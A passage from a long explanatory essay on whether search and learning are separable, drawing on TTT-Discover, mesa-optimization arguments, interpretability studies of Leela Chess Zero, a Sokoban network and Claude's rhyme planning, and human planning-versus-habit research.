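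The partial scores worked like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe, which let the burglar set one dial at a time. The base model's 128 attempts had no such feedback, so the experiment compares blind sampling with guided learning. A search that kept the best partial programs and improved them might also have made progress. Still, the experiment shows that training can reach solutions that sampling does not find in a realistic number of attempts. In further tests, such training carried over to harder and recombined versions of familiar problems, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

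*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the limits of the base model. Where the model already succeeds sometimes, training mostly makes success more frequent, but near those limits it may produce new behaviour. This is more plausible than the view that training always does one or the other. A single score doesn't show which has happened, because a trained model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem and worse with 256. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown recommends evaluating models by plotting performance against the amount of computation used.

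### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton has since described a pattern common to search and reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system generates different options, tests them and keeps the ones that work. He finds the same steps in evolution, the scientific method and planning.

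Sutton uses the pattern to explain what ordinary generative AI lacks. A language model easily produces variants, but it needs a test to identify which of the new ones are good. The test can be a person picking the best of several images, a proof checker, or a set of software tests. He counts AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery, because such feedback lets them select the good variants.

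The pattern fits TTT-Discover very well, since the method generates solutions, scores them, and keeps the good ones by using them as starting points and updating the parameters. It fits some kinds of learning less well. When a network trains on labelled photographs, gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than generating several versions and selecting among them. Sutton sees random variation in a network's starting parameters, but he notes that it comes mostly at the beginning. The pattern therefore covers search, reinforcement learning and evolution, but not much of the learning that produced today's speech and vision systems.

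### Can the difference in role save the distinction?

A defender of the two-part division can accept all this and still say that search and learning differ in role. Search produces a result for the problem at hand, while learning produces one that the system keeps for later problems. Under this rule, Mitchell's program learns even though it compares hypotheses, and Dyna learns even though it simulates its experience, because the program's definition and Dyna's table of values remain in use. AlphaZero's visit counts are a search result when the program uses them to pick a move, and they contribute to learning when training adjusts the network to match them.

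The rule works well for systems in which an engineer decides what to keep. Whatever still helps after someone clears the temporary memory counts as learned, and the engineer can set this criterion before looking inside the system.

In other cases, the rule depends on what counts as one problem. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of its search tree below that move and uses it in the search for the next one. This would be learning if each move is a separate problem, because a result is kept for later problems, but it is search if the whole game is one problem. Rute raised a similar question about DeepSeek-Prover, another system that proves theorems. He suggested that if the system had already tried each test problem many times during reinforcement learning, its score might reflect that training more than any search at test time. He added that this might be too cynical and that he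 had not investigated the details.

The table arranges several cases by how long the result stays in use.

| What the system keeps | How long it remains in use |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts in a reasoning model's text | Until the model finishes its answer |
| Part of AlphaGo Zero's search tree | The following moves of one game |
| Wang's network's memory of the slot machines | One episode of 100 pulls |
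| TTT-Discover's parameter changes | Thousands of attempts at one problem |
| AlphaProof's training on variants | The variants and the target problem |
| AlphaZero's trained parameters | Every later game |

The top row is easy to classify as search and the bottom row as learning. No row marks the point where one becomes the other, so the rule can only place the cases in between on a scale. The scale is still useful because the number of later uses determines whether the result of a large computation is worth keeping, as in the break-even calculation.

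Knowing a system's role also gives little information about how it works. The image classifier that trains on one photograph would count as searching if it discarded the changes afterwards, even though it never compares two answers. Another difficulty is that a search result can be a lasting improvement even if the model that found it retains no changes. TTT-Discover's trained parameters have no further use once the task is over, but the fast program it found can keep saving time whenever someone runs it. The team timed programs on only one type of graphics processor, yet the best one also beat every human entry on three other types.

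These difficulties are manageable for the claim about design, because engineers can define the problem and decide what their system retains. The claim about cognition holds only if such boundaries exist in minds, where no one has defined them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of travelling to work in the morning, when the traveller has to solve the problem of getting there that day while gaining experience for later journeys.

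## Whether trained neural networks search internally

Engineers wrote AlphaZero's tree search, but a trained network learns its own procedures, so researchers have to look for any search among millions of parameters. They have looked for one in networks that play chess and Sokoban, and for signs of planning in a language model. Finding an identifiable search part would mean that learning can produce the two-part design by itself. If networks solve hard problems without one, capable systems may not all need search, even though engineers add it to some.

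### Reasons to expect search and reasons to doubt it

Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a simple way to produce complicated behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, illustrate this with a long maze. A description of the correct path has to list every turn, but a program that finds a path through any maze can be short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general program even when the network is trained on only one maze.

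They also expect search to pay off when situations vary. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of remaining options. It can spend f(x) of them on a network that does x bits of search for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

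Suppose training provides P = 1,000 bits in total, and 10 bits of search ability take 400 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without search and 60 + 10 = 70 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 6 + 10 = 16 with it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but they concluded that a plain network that learned to play chess well by reinforcement learning would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

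Ivan Vendrov predicts the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He argues that programmers value short programs because they save them time, whereas a network is trained with a fixed amount of computation. He imagines a network that must produce an answer in at most 50 sequential steps. Any computation it uses to generate and check candidates can't be used to improve a direct answer. Training might therefore produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" rather than search.

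The two sides agree on a good deal, but disagree about whether the pressure for search or against it is stronger in ordinary networks. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a penalty on computing time discourages search, and they expect a memory that carries over between steps to encourage it. They also warn that gradient descent may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which offer few regularities to exploit. Both sides treat evolution as a special case, because genes specify a brain only indirectly, which favours compact procedures.

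### Strong chess without a tree search

Chess is a good test because a network can now play it very well without a tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on 15.3 billion evaluations of chess moves from the engine Stockfish 16, which spent 50 milliseconds on each. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with tree search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

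The program still does a little search outside the network, one move deep. It runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In tests with a smaller network, a version that output a move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that scored every move. Much of that gap probably came from the larger number of training examples available for scoring moves. The program also used Stockfish to finish won games. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest, because the network alone tended to switch between different ways of winning.

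Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with eight layers solved 79.5%, but going beyond 16 layers brought no improvement. An internal search that runs layer by layer would need depth, but so would any other calculation with many steps, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. The experiments show that a network can learn to reproduce much of what an engine's search produces, whether by learned shortcuts or by an internal search.

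### Reading activations and changing them

To study what happens inside a network, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes an input. They can train a probe, a small and often linear model, to predict something from those activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Researchers usually train a second probe on an untrained network's activations or on the raw input, to check that the first probe isn't computing the answer itself.

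A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a bank's network predicts which borrowers will repay. A probe might recover each borrower's postcode from the activations even if the postcode has no effect on the prediction, because the network retains it from the input.

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information encoded in its activations. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running and records what happens to the output. If replacing one encoded postcode with another changes the predictions in the expected way, the network uses postcodes. Crude changes can disrupt a network in many ways, so a good experiment also makes changes of similar size elsewhere and compares the effects.

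### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine with the same basic design as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

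To test this, they made a copy of each position with one small change, such as a missing piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. Replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands, such as h4, had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% for the correct first move to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

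They also traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, and one head in the twelfth layer often carried it from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single number that controls this connection to zero lowered the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move's destination in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

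The interventions are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show that Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues say they did not test. The researchers also deliberately selected difficult positions, so Leela may choose most of its moves in some simpler way.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles where it divided its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if Leela compares the two continuations. However, the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that makes one of the two favoured moves less likely makes the other more likely. The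 result is therefore good evidence that each first move depends on its own continuation, but weaker evidence that Leela has a step that compares the continuations.

Cruz also found effects of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, counting both players' moves. The mechanism varied with the type of position, whereas a tree search would handle all types by the same procedure. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went elsewhere, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. The same patterns had similar effects at different points in a sequence, which suggests something more general than memorised positions, but Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the findings.

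A study of a newer Leela network provides more evidence that it considers several moves at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activations into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook protects. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they found the 100 most influential features. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features that appeared in either set.

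In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 28.75%. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for rook protection onto h7, as if a rook were guarding the pawn, the probability fell to 9.32%. The network therefore evaluates this move partly by whether the opponent can recapture. It evaluates other moves at the same time, largely through other features. Some of this separation between moves follows from the network's design, since its output stage calculates each move's score from the activations of that move's start and end squares. Scoring moves in parallel also does not show that the network predicts where each move leads and chooses on that basis.

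### When look-ahead does not determine the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found evidence against such a selection step. They fed each layer's activations from the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied directly into the output stage, to see which move the network would have played if its later layers had contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output.

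They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square still influenced the output, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead still worked, but the network chose a different move. In 68.3% of cases this was a quiet move, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check, whereas 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

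Leela's network has a second output, a value function. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A program that compared the values after both moves would therefore nearly always have found the solution. The policy network apparently does not make even this short comparison reliably.

These results don't fully fit either prediction. The network represents future moves and uses them, so it does more than apply stored rules to the current position. But learned preferences can override the result of looking ahead, and nobody has found anything in the network that resembles a full tree search. A reader of Vendrov's post suggested that networks would learn many heuristics and use them to make search more efficient, and Vendrov agreed that they might already be doing so. That description fits the evidence on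 Leela best.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that applies its three layers three times before every move and carries its memory over to the next move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, without being given a world model or a planning procedure.

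In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count such a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, yet it performed far better than one that read the board directly. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

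As the network ran, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one example, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that runs in both directions in parallel. They also report that they could steer the network by editing its plans, and that the plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation.

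*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports tests on harder levels. Its probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to change a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck.

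A probe can predict well from information that has little effect on the network's choices. A second probe, for the direction in which the player would move, scored 72.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, not far below the 86.4 of the probe for boxes. But editing the planned direction changed the player's movement in only 7.1% of cases. The network contains both kinds of information, though its choices depend much more on the plan for the boxes, at least in the form that the probes could find.

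The two groups interpret the evidence for search differently. Bush and colleagues count the replacement of bad routes as evaluation. The other group found that the network revised its plans, but did not find evidence that it held several complete plans at once or estimated how good each one was. The benefit of extra thinking steps was also unrelated to the number of positions that A* had to examine on the same level. This group concludes with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans, but allows that it may use some other heuristic. The safest reading is that the network builds and repairs one plan, which is search in Newell and Simon's sense but not narrow search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further and describes much of how the network represents and extends its plan.

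The network also sometimes walks in circles before it makes a push, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. Training apparently favoured this circling because it gives the network more computation before an irreversible action. Extra thinking steps help partly by preventing early mistakes.

Sokoban does little to decide between the two predictions about internal search. Its levels vary widely and the network has a memory, so Hubinger and colleagues would expect search. Vendrov made an exception for very similar tasks. Chess is a harder test for the view that training favours search, because Leela's policy network must produce its answer in a single pass.

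### Rhymes in a language model

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), report a related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. It normally ended that line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

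The interventions show that the model selected a word in advance and that this word affected how it wrote the rest of the line. Two possible endings were active together, which is closer to a set of candidates than anything found in the Sokoban network. But a learned association between sounds could supply both words, and the experiment does not show that the model drafted a line for each and chose the better one. The method also relies on a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

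### Changing one part and keeping the rest

A clean split also requires that researchers can change the search part without disabling the rest. In the rhyme experiment, the model still wrote fluently after researchers replaced its chosen word. But they had edited the plan and left whatever produces plans in place. Most of the Sokoban interventions did the same. When researchers forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped interfering, it usually made a better plan and followed it.

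One Sokoban experiment separates planning from action. The network's final stage, which turns its activations into moves, can only handle boards of a fixed size. The researchers replaced this stage with their probes, which read the plan directly. Although the network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, the remaining part could then solve some much larger levels, including one of 13 by 17. The part that builds plans can therefore work with a different output stage, but the experiment does not separate planning from everything else the network has learned about Sokoban.

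Look-ahead in Leela is harder to isolate. Jenner and colleagues note that the heads that trace where a piece could move next probably also serve simpler purposes, so removing them would also damage other abilities. Leela's newer network also spreads similar work over several layers. In the position with checkmate on h7, three features carried information from White's bishop, which protected the queen. When Lin and colleagues cut that connection in all three, the probability of the winning move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. A stronger edit to the same features reduced it to 0.7%.

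Researchers can adjust the balance between look-ahead and learned caution, but doing so has side effects. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 519 more puzzles out of 10,000 but failed 129 it had previously solved. Engineers can switch off AlphaZero's tree search and measure how well the network plays without it, but nobody has yet done this with the look-ahead inside Leela.

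## Whether human thinking divides into search and learning

Researchers have to infer how people think from choices, brain activity and the effects of brain damage, because they can't delete a search procedure or freeze a set of parameters in a person. In psychology and neuroscience, the closest equivalent to the division between search and learning is the distinction between planning and habit.

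Psychologists test whether an action is a habit by making its reward unappealing. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, and the food later makes it ill. A rat that plans should stop pressing, because it can predict that the lever will bring food it no longer wants. A rat acting from habit will keep pressing, because pressing was rewarded in the past.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the two strategies as algorithms. A model-based strategy uses a world model to predict where each action would lead, then picks the one with the best prospects. A model-free strategy keeps a single value for each action, which rises when the action turns out better than expected and falls when it turns out worse. In their theory, the brain runs both and relies more on whichever gives less uncertain estimates.

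The distinction between model-based and model-free strategies does not quite match the one between search and learning, because both strategies have to learn, one a world model and the other values. When choosing an action, a model-based strategy does narrow search if it compares the predicted results of several actions, while a model-free strategy looks up the values it has already learned.

### The two-step task

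*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a gambling game in which the two strategies lead to different choices. In each of 201 rounds, a player first chooses between two symbols, which we can call X and Y. X brings up a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and Y does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, which pay money with different probabilities. These probabilities drift between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning.

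Suppose a player's estimates are all 50%. The player chooses X, which unusually leads to the pink screen, and wins. If a win moves an estimate one fifth of the way to 100%, the estimate for the winning pink option rises to 60%. A model-free player also raises X to 60%, because X came before the win, and becomes more likely to choose X again. A model-based player considers where each symbol usually leads. X is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and Y is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so this player becomes more likely to switch to Y.

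Over many rounds, a purely model-free player repeats a symbol more often after a win on either screen, while a purely model-based player repeats it more often after a win on the usual screen or a loss on the unusual one.

The 17 participants showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when they had won on the unusual screen. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes the values from the two strategies:

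Q = w·Q(model-based) + (1 − w)·Q(model-free)

The median weight, w, was 0.39. With that weight, the player in the example would value X at about 0.57 and Y at about 0.53, and would still lean towards X, though less than a model-free player would. People varied a good deal, with the effect of winning clear in 14 participants, the sign of planning clear in 10, and both clear in 7.

The 39% figure is probably not a fixed share of human thinking. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that people had no incentive to be model-based in the original game, and also analyses a newer version in which planning earns more reward.

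Brain scans suggested that the systems behind these choices are more closely connected than they would be if they worked separately and the brain combined their recommendations at the end. The scans measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards. Researchers had generally attributed this response to a model-free system, which would not use information about where X and Y usually lead. Daw and colleagues found that the activity also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning.

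Brain scans suggest that a planner's predictions may help train the model-free system, which could later act on the planner's recommendations without new planning. That would be a form of amortisation. The scans are limited evidence because they measure blood oxygen and may combine signals from several sources. However, *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) reports similar findings from recordings of dopamine, the chemical that carries prediction errors.

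### What the two strategies share

Collins and Cockburn accept that the distinction has been productive, but they argue that researchers too readily treat it as a division between two parts of the mind. One problem is that other processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, working memory, the small store of things a person currently has in mind, can make a player appear to use either strategy. A player who remembers only the last result, staying after a win and switching after a loss, can look model-free without keeping any long-run values. With a little more memory, a model-free player can look like a planner. The player might store separate values for different recent events, including one for "Y, just after a win on pink". That value can rise through experience until the player switches to Y in the right circumstances, without predicting where Y leads.

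Planners can also appear to act from habit. A planner has to identify its goal, find a path to it in the world model and carry out the plan. An error at any of these stages can produce the wrong action, so the rat that keeps pressing the lever might be planning with an outdated goal.

The strategies also share components. Both need a way to judge how good an outcome is and a way to balance choosing the best-looking option against trying others. The value of food, for example, depends on hunger. Planning can use model-free values to avoid calculating every later step, much as AlphaZero's search uses its value function. If an experiment makes people "more model-based", any of these components could be responsible.

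Collins and Cockburn also question whether the model-free strategy is the same as habit. People who plan more in the two-step task also tend to respond more to changes in a reward's value, as expected. But researchers have struggled to find a similar link between model-free choice and habits, and strong habits are hard to produce in a laboratory.

The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, falls between the two strategies. For each situation s, it stores how often the agent can expect to be in every other situation s′ from then on, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is then

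V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)·R(s′)

where M is the stored expectation and R is the reward in each situation. Consider again the agent that walks through rooms A, B and C and gets a reward of 1 on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, the expected visits to C from A come to 0.9² = 0.81, so A has a value of 0.81. If the reward doubles, the agent only has to learn the new reward at C, and the formula immediately gives A a value of 1.62. A model-free agent would have to walk the route several more times. But if a door opens directly from A to C, the stored visits still describe the old route, whereas a planner that knows about the door can use it at once.

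An agent with a successor representation can respond to some changes as a planner would, without simulating sequences of actions. The two-step task involves this sort of change, because the payoffs drift while the routes to the screens stay the same. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (2020) simulates the task by combining a successor representation with a model-free learner. The task is therefore good evidence that people's choices depend on where actions lead, but it does not identify a separate search process. An experiment that changed the routes would be a better test for such a process.

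### Recognition and search in chess

Comparing experts with beginners is another way to study how search and learning relate. Experts have had years to store what they have learned, so if learning gradually replaces search, they should search less.

Early research on chess seemed to support the division of human thinking into search and learning. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players, but did not look much further ahead. They were also very good at reconstructing a position from a game after seeing it for a few seconds. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this skill by proposing that masters store large numbers of chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as units. In their experiments, the masters' advantage in recall disappeared when the pieces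 were placed at random.

Gobet and Lane's *The CHREST Architecture of Cognition* describes a program that develops this theory. CHREST scans positions from masters' games with a simulated eye and stores chunks, some of which grow into templates, larger patterns with slots for details that vary. Its limits are meant to match human ones. It can hold three chunks in visual short-term memory and needs eight seconds to learn a new one. To simulate grandmasters, it needs more than 300,000 chunks, which at that rate would take over 660 hours of uninterrupted learning.

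The program predicted that masters would remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, because masters know so many chunks that a few should turn up by chance even in a random position. This contradicted Chase and Simon's result, but a re-analysis of earlier studies, together with new data, confirmed the prediction. Chase and Simon's sample had been too small to reveal the difference.

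Gobet and Lane summarise their approach as "cognition is perception". CHREST's stored knowledge determines where its simulated eye moves, and what the eye looks at determines what CHREST learns next. Perception and learning are therefore hard to separate in this account, and recognition replaces much of the search that would otherwise be needed. But recognition alone has not produced a strong chess player. CHUMP, a program based on the same ideas, linked patterns directly to moves and played at a fairly low level. It did better in positions that call for general judgement than in those that require looking ahead.

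Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving*, examined a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once. He had little time to look ahead, yet his rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments, which suggests much of his strength came from recognition. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 Elo points without its search, though playing quickly only shortens a grandmaster's search.

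Recognition can also make search easier. Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, suggests that templates help players look ahead by letting them store positions quickly and fill in details that fade from the mind's eye. Templates may let players search through familiar types of position as well as individual moves. On this view, an expert who searches no more than a weaker player may still search better.

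### Planning depth and practice

Chess is too complicated for researchers to model individual players' moves precisely. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players try to place four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board, and the game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

Researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and then explores the most promising continuations. It drops branches with low scores and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person might. It predicted about 41% of people's moves, far more than random guessing would. The squares it examined resembled those that players looked at, and its predictions were less accurate without the tree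 search. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the program's search tree, counting both players' moves.

Thirty people played five sessions, and their estimated planning depth increased by about one move. They also played faster in later sessions, so longer thinking doesn't explain the increase. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, of which Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Their judgements about which features matter did not improve. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, planning depth increased, and their judgements, which had started out worse, improved too.

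So practice did not replace search in this game. The experienced players were also better at reconstructing the features that the program uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues think that recognizing these features more clearly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. In the puzzle with two bent nails, by contrast, practice left almost nothing to search for, because the problem is the same every time and the solver can remember the whole answer. Board positions keep changing, so learning to judge them quickly is more useful.

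Thirty other people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. More time increased their estimated planning depth but did not make them stronger players. They also seemed to overlook more features when given longer, which may have cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead. In Jones's Hex programs, by contrast, more search reliably improved play over a wide range of training. Search and attention appear harder to change separately in people, though both were estimated using the same fitted program.

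Estimates of planning depth also depend on how the program used to model players' search decides when to stop. The program estimated that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than players themselves reported, and a version that stopped once its choice was settled gave lower estimates. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search as the main framework for modelling human planning, so many studies face the same difficulty of inferring depth from a model that assumes search.

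Newer experiments measure planning more directly. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) uses puzzles in which people collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require planning a route through as many as eight. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) estimates how far ahead people plan by comparing where they look before moving with the shortest routes through the next one to four goals.

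A study of beginners supports the idea that deep search develops with experience. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games, each only once. A model that looked one move ahead, and judged whether the move helped the player or blocked the opponent, predicted their choices best in 37 of 41 games. On average, it gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that a model searching about five moves ahead gave them.

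The deeper model also used a more sophisticated method to evaluate positions, so search depth may not explain the whole difference. Towards the end of games, when fewer moves remained, models that searched further ahead did about as well. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't form a single scale from one move to six. Collins, Zhang and colleagues do not explain how beginners become experts, but even first-time players seem to search a little.

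People also seem to search before they have ever played a game. In another experiment, 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated each side's chances. Their answers were most consistent with imagining about six quick games between players who look one move ahead. Many participants had probably played tic-tac-toe or something similar, though, so the experiment does not show that people can search without earlier learning.

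### What brain damage separates

Brain damage is the nearest equivalent in psychology to removing a component from a program. According to Daw and colleagues, animals can still act from habit after damage to regions associated with planning, and can still pursue goals after damage to regions associated with habit. These findings are better evidence than results from the two-step task that one system can change without the other. Each system can apparently work alone, although the brain scans suggest that they exchange information when both are intact.

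Brain damage can also impair one kind of learning while sparing another. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could still hold a conversation, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he did not remember having done the task before.

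H.M. therefore learned in Simon's sense, since experience lastingly improved his performance, but he could not learn that he had practised. A theory with a single learning component cannot explain why he kept one ability and lost the other. Collins and Cockburn describe a long line of research that links the hippocampus to declarative learning (of facts and events that people can report) and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, to procedural learning of skills. They add that the two systems can cooperate. For instance, the brain may recall particular past events to improve its estimate of an action's value.

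The hippocampus also seems to contribute to planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues cite studies in which certain hippocampal cells in animals fired in sequences that matched possible routes ahead, especially when an animal paused at a choice point. If the hippocampus helps both to store events and to examine possible futures, any division of the brain into a search part and a learning part would have to split it.

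None of these findings shows that search and learning cover all of human thinking. Most of the experiments involve tasks with clear goals, and Collins and Cockburn point out that the distinction between model-based and model-free choice takes no account of a person's emotional state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also leave out creating rules and judging similarity. In the two-step task, the experimenters had already decided what the options were and which screens counted as different situations. Outside the laboratory, people have to work this out for themselves, and often break a task into smaller ones before they plan.

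## What the two terms leave out

Setting up a problem may belong to neither search nor learning. An undated post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technologies, accepts that some kind of evolutionary search probably goes on in the brain. It adds that nobody understands well what sets up the search spaces and defines the standards for scoring. This leads to an objection to the claim about cognition, which has four steps:

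1. A search needs a space of candidates, a way to generate them and a standard for scoring them.
2. Learning needs a signal that separates improvements from other changes, and a form in which to keep the results.
3. Neither process supplies its own requirements.
4. Something else has to supply them, so search and learning are not the whole account.

It is easy to overlook that a program needs a form in which to express what it learns. Tom Mitchell's concept-learning program worked with objects that were large or small, red or blue, and circles or triangles. These eight kinds of object can make up 2⁸ = 256 categories, but the program could express only 27 of them, so it could never learn "red or a circle", however many examples it saw.

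Allowing all 256 categories would not help. Suppose the program is told that a small red circle belongs to the category and a large blue triangle doesn't. These examples fit 64 categories, and each of the other objects is in exactly half of them, so the examples provide no reason to include it or leave it out. The program can generalise only because its definitions are restricted, and it did not learn that restriction from its examples.

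The third step is the most open to dispute. It is true of a single run of search or learning, but an earlier run may have produced what the current one needs. The objection therefore depends on where people and programs get their problem formulations, their sense of what is relevant, and their goals.

### Formulating the problem

In the mutilated chessboard puzzle, someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off an eight-by-eight board. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

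*Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) classes the mutilated chessboard problem as a move problem, the kind with a clear problem space that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver was meant to handle. A solver could find out whether dominoes can cover the cut board by trying every arrangement, but there are a great many. The uncut board has 12,988,816 complete coverings.

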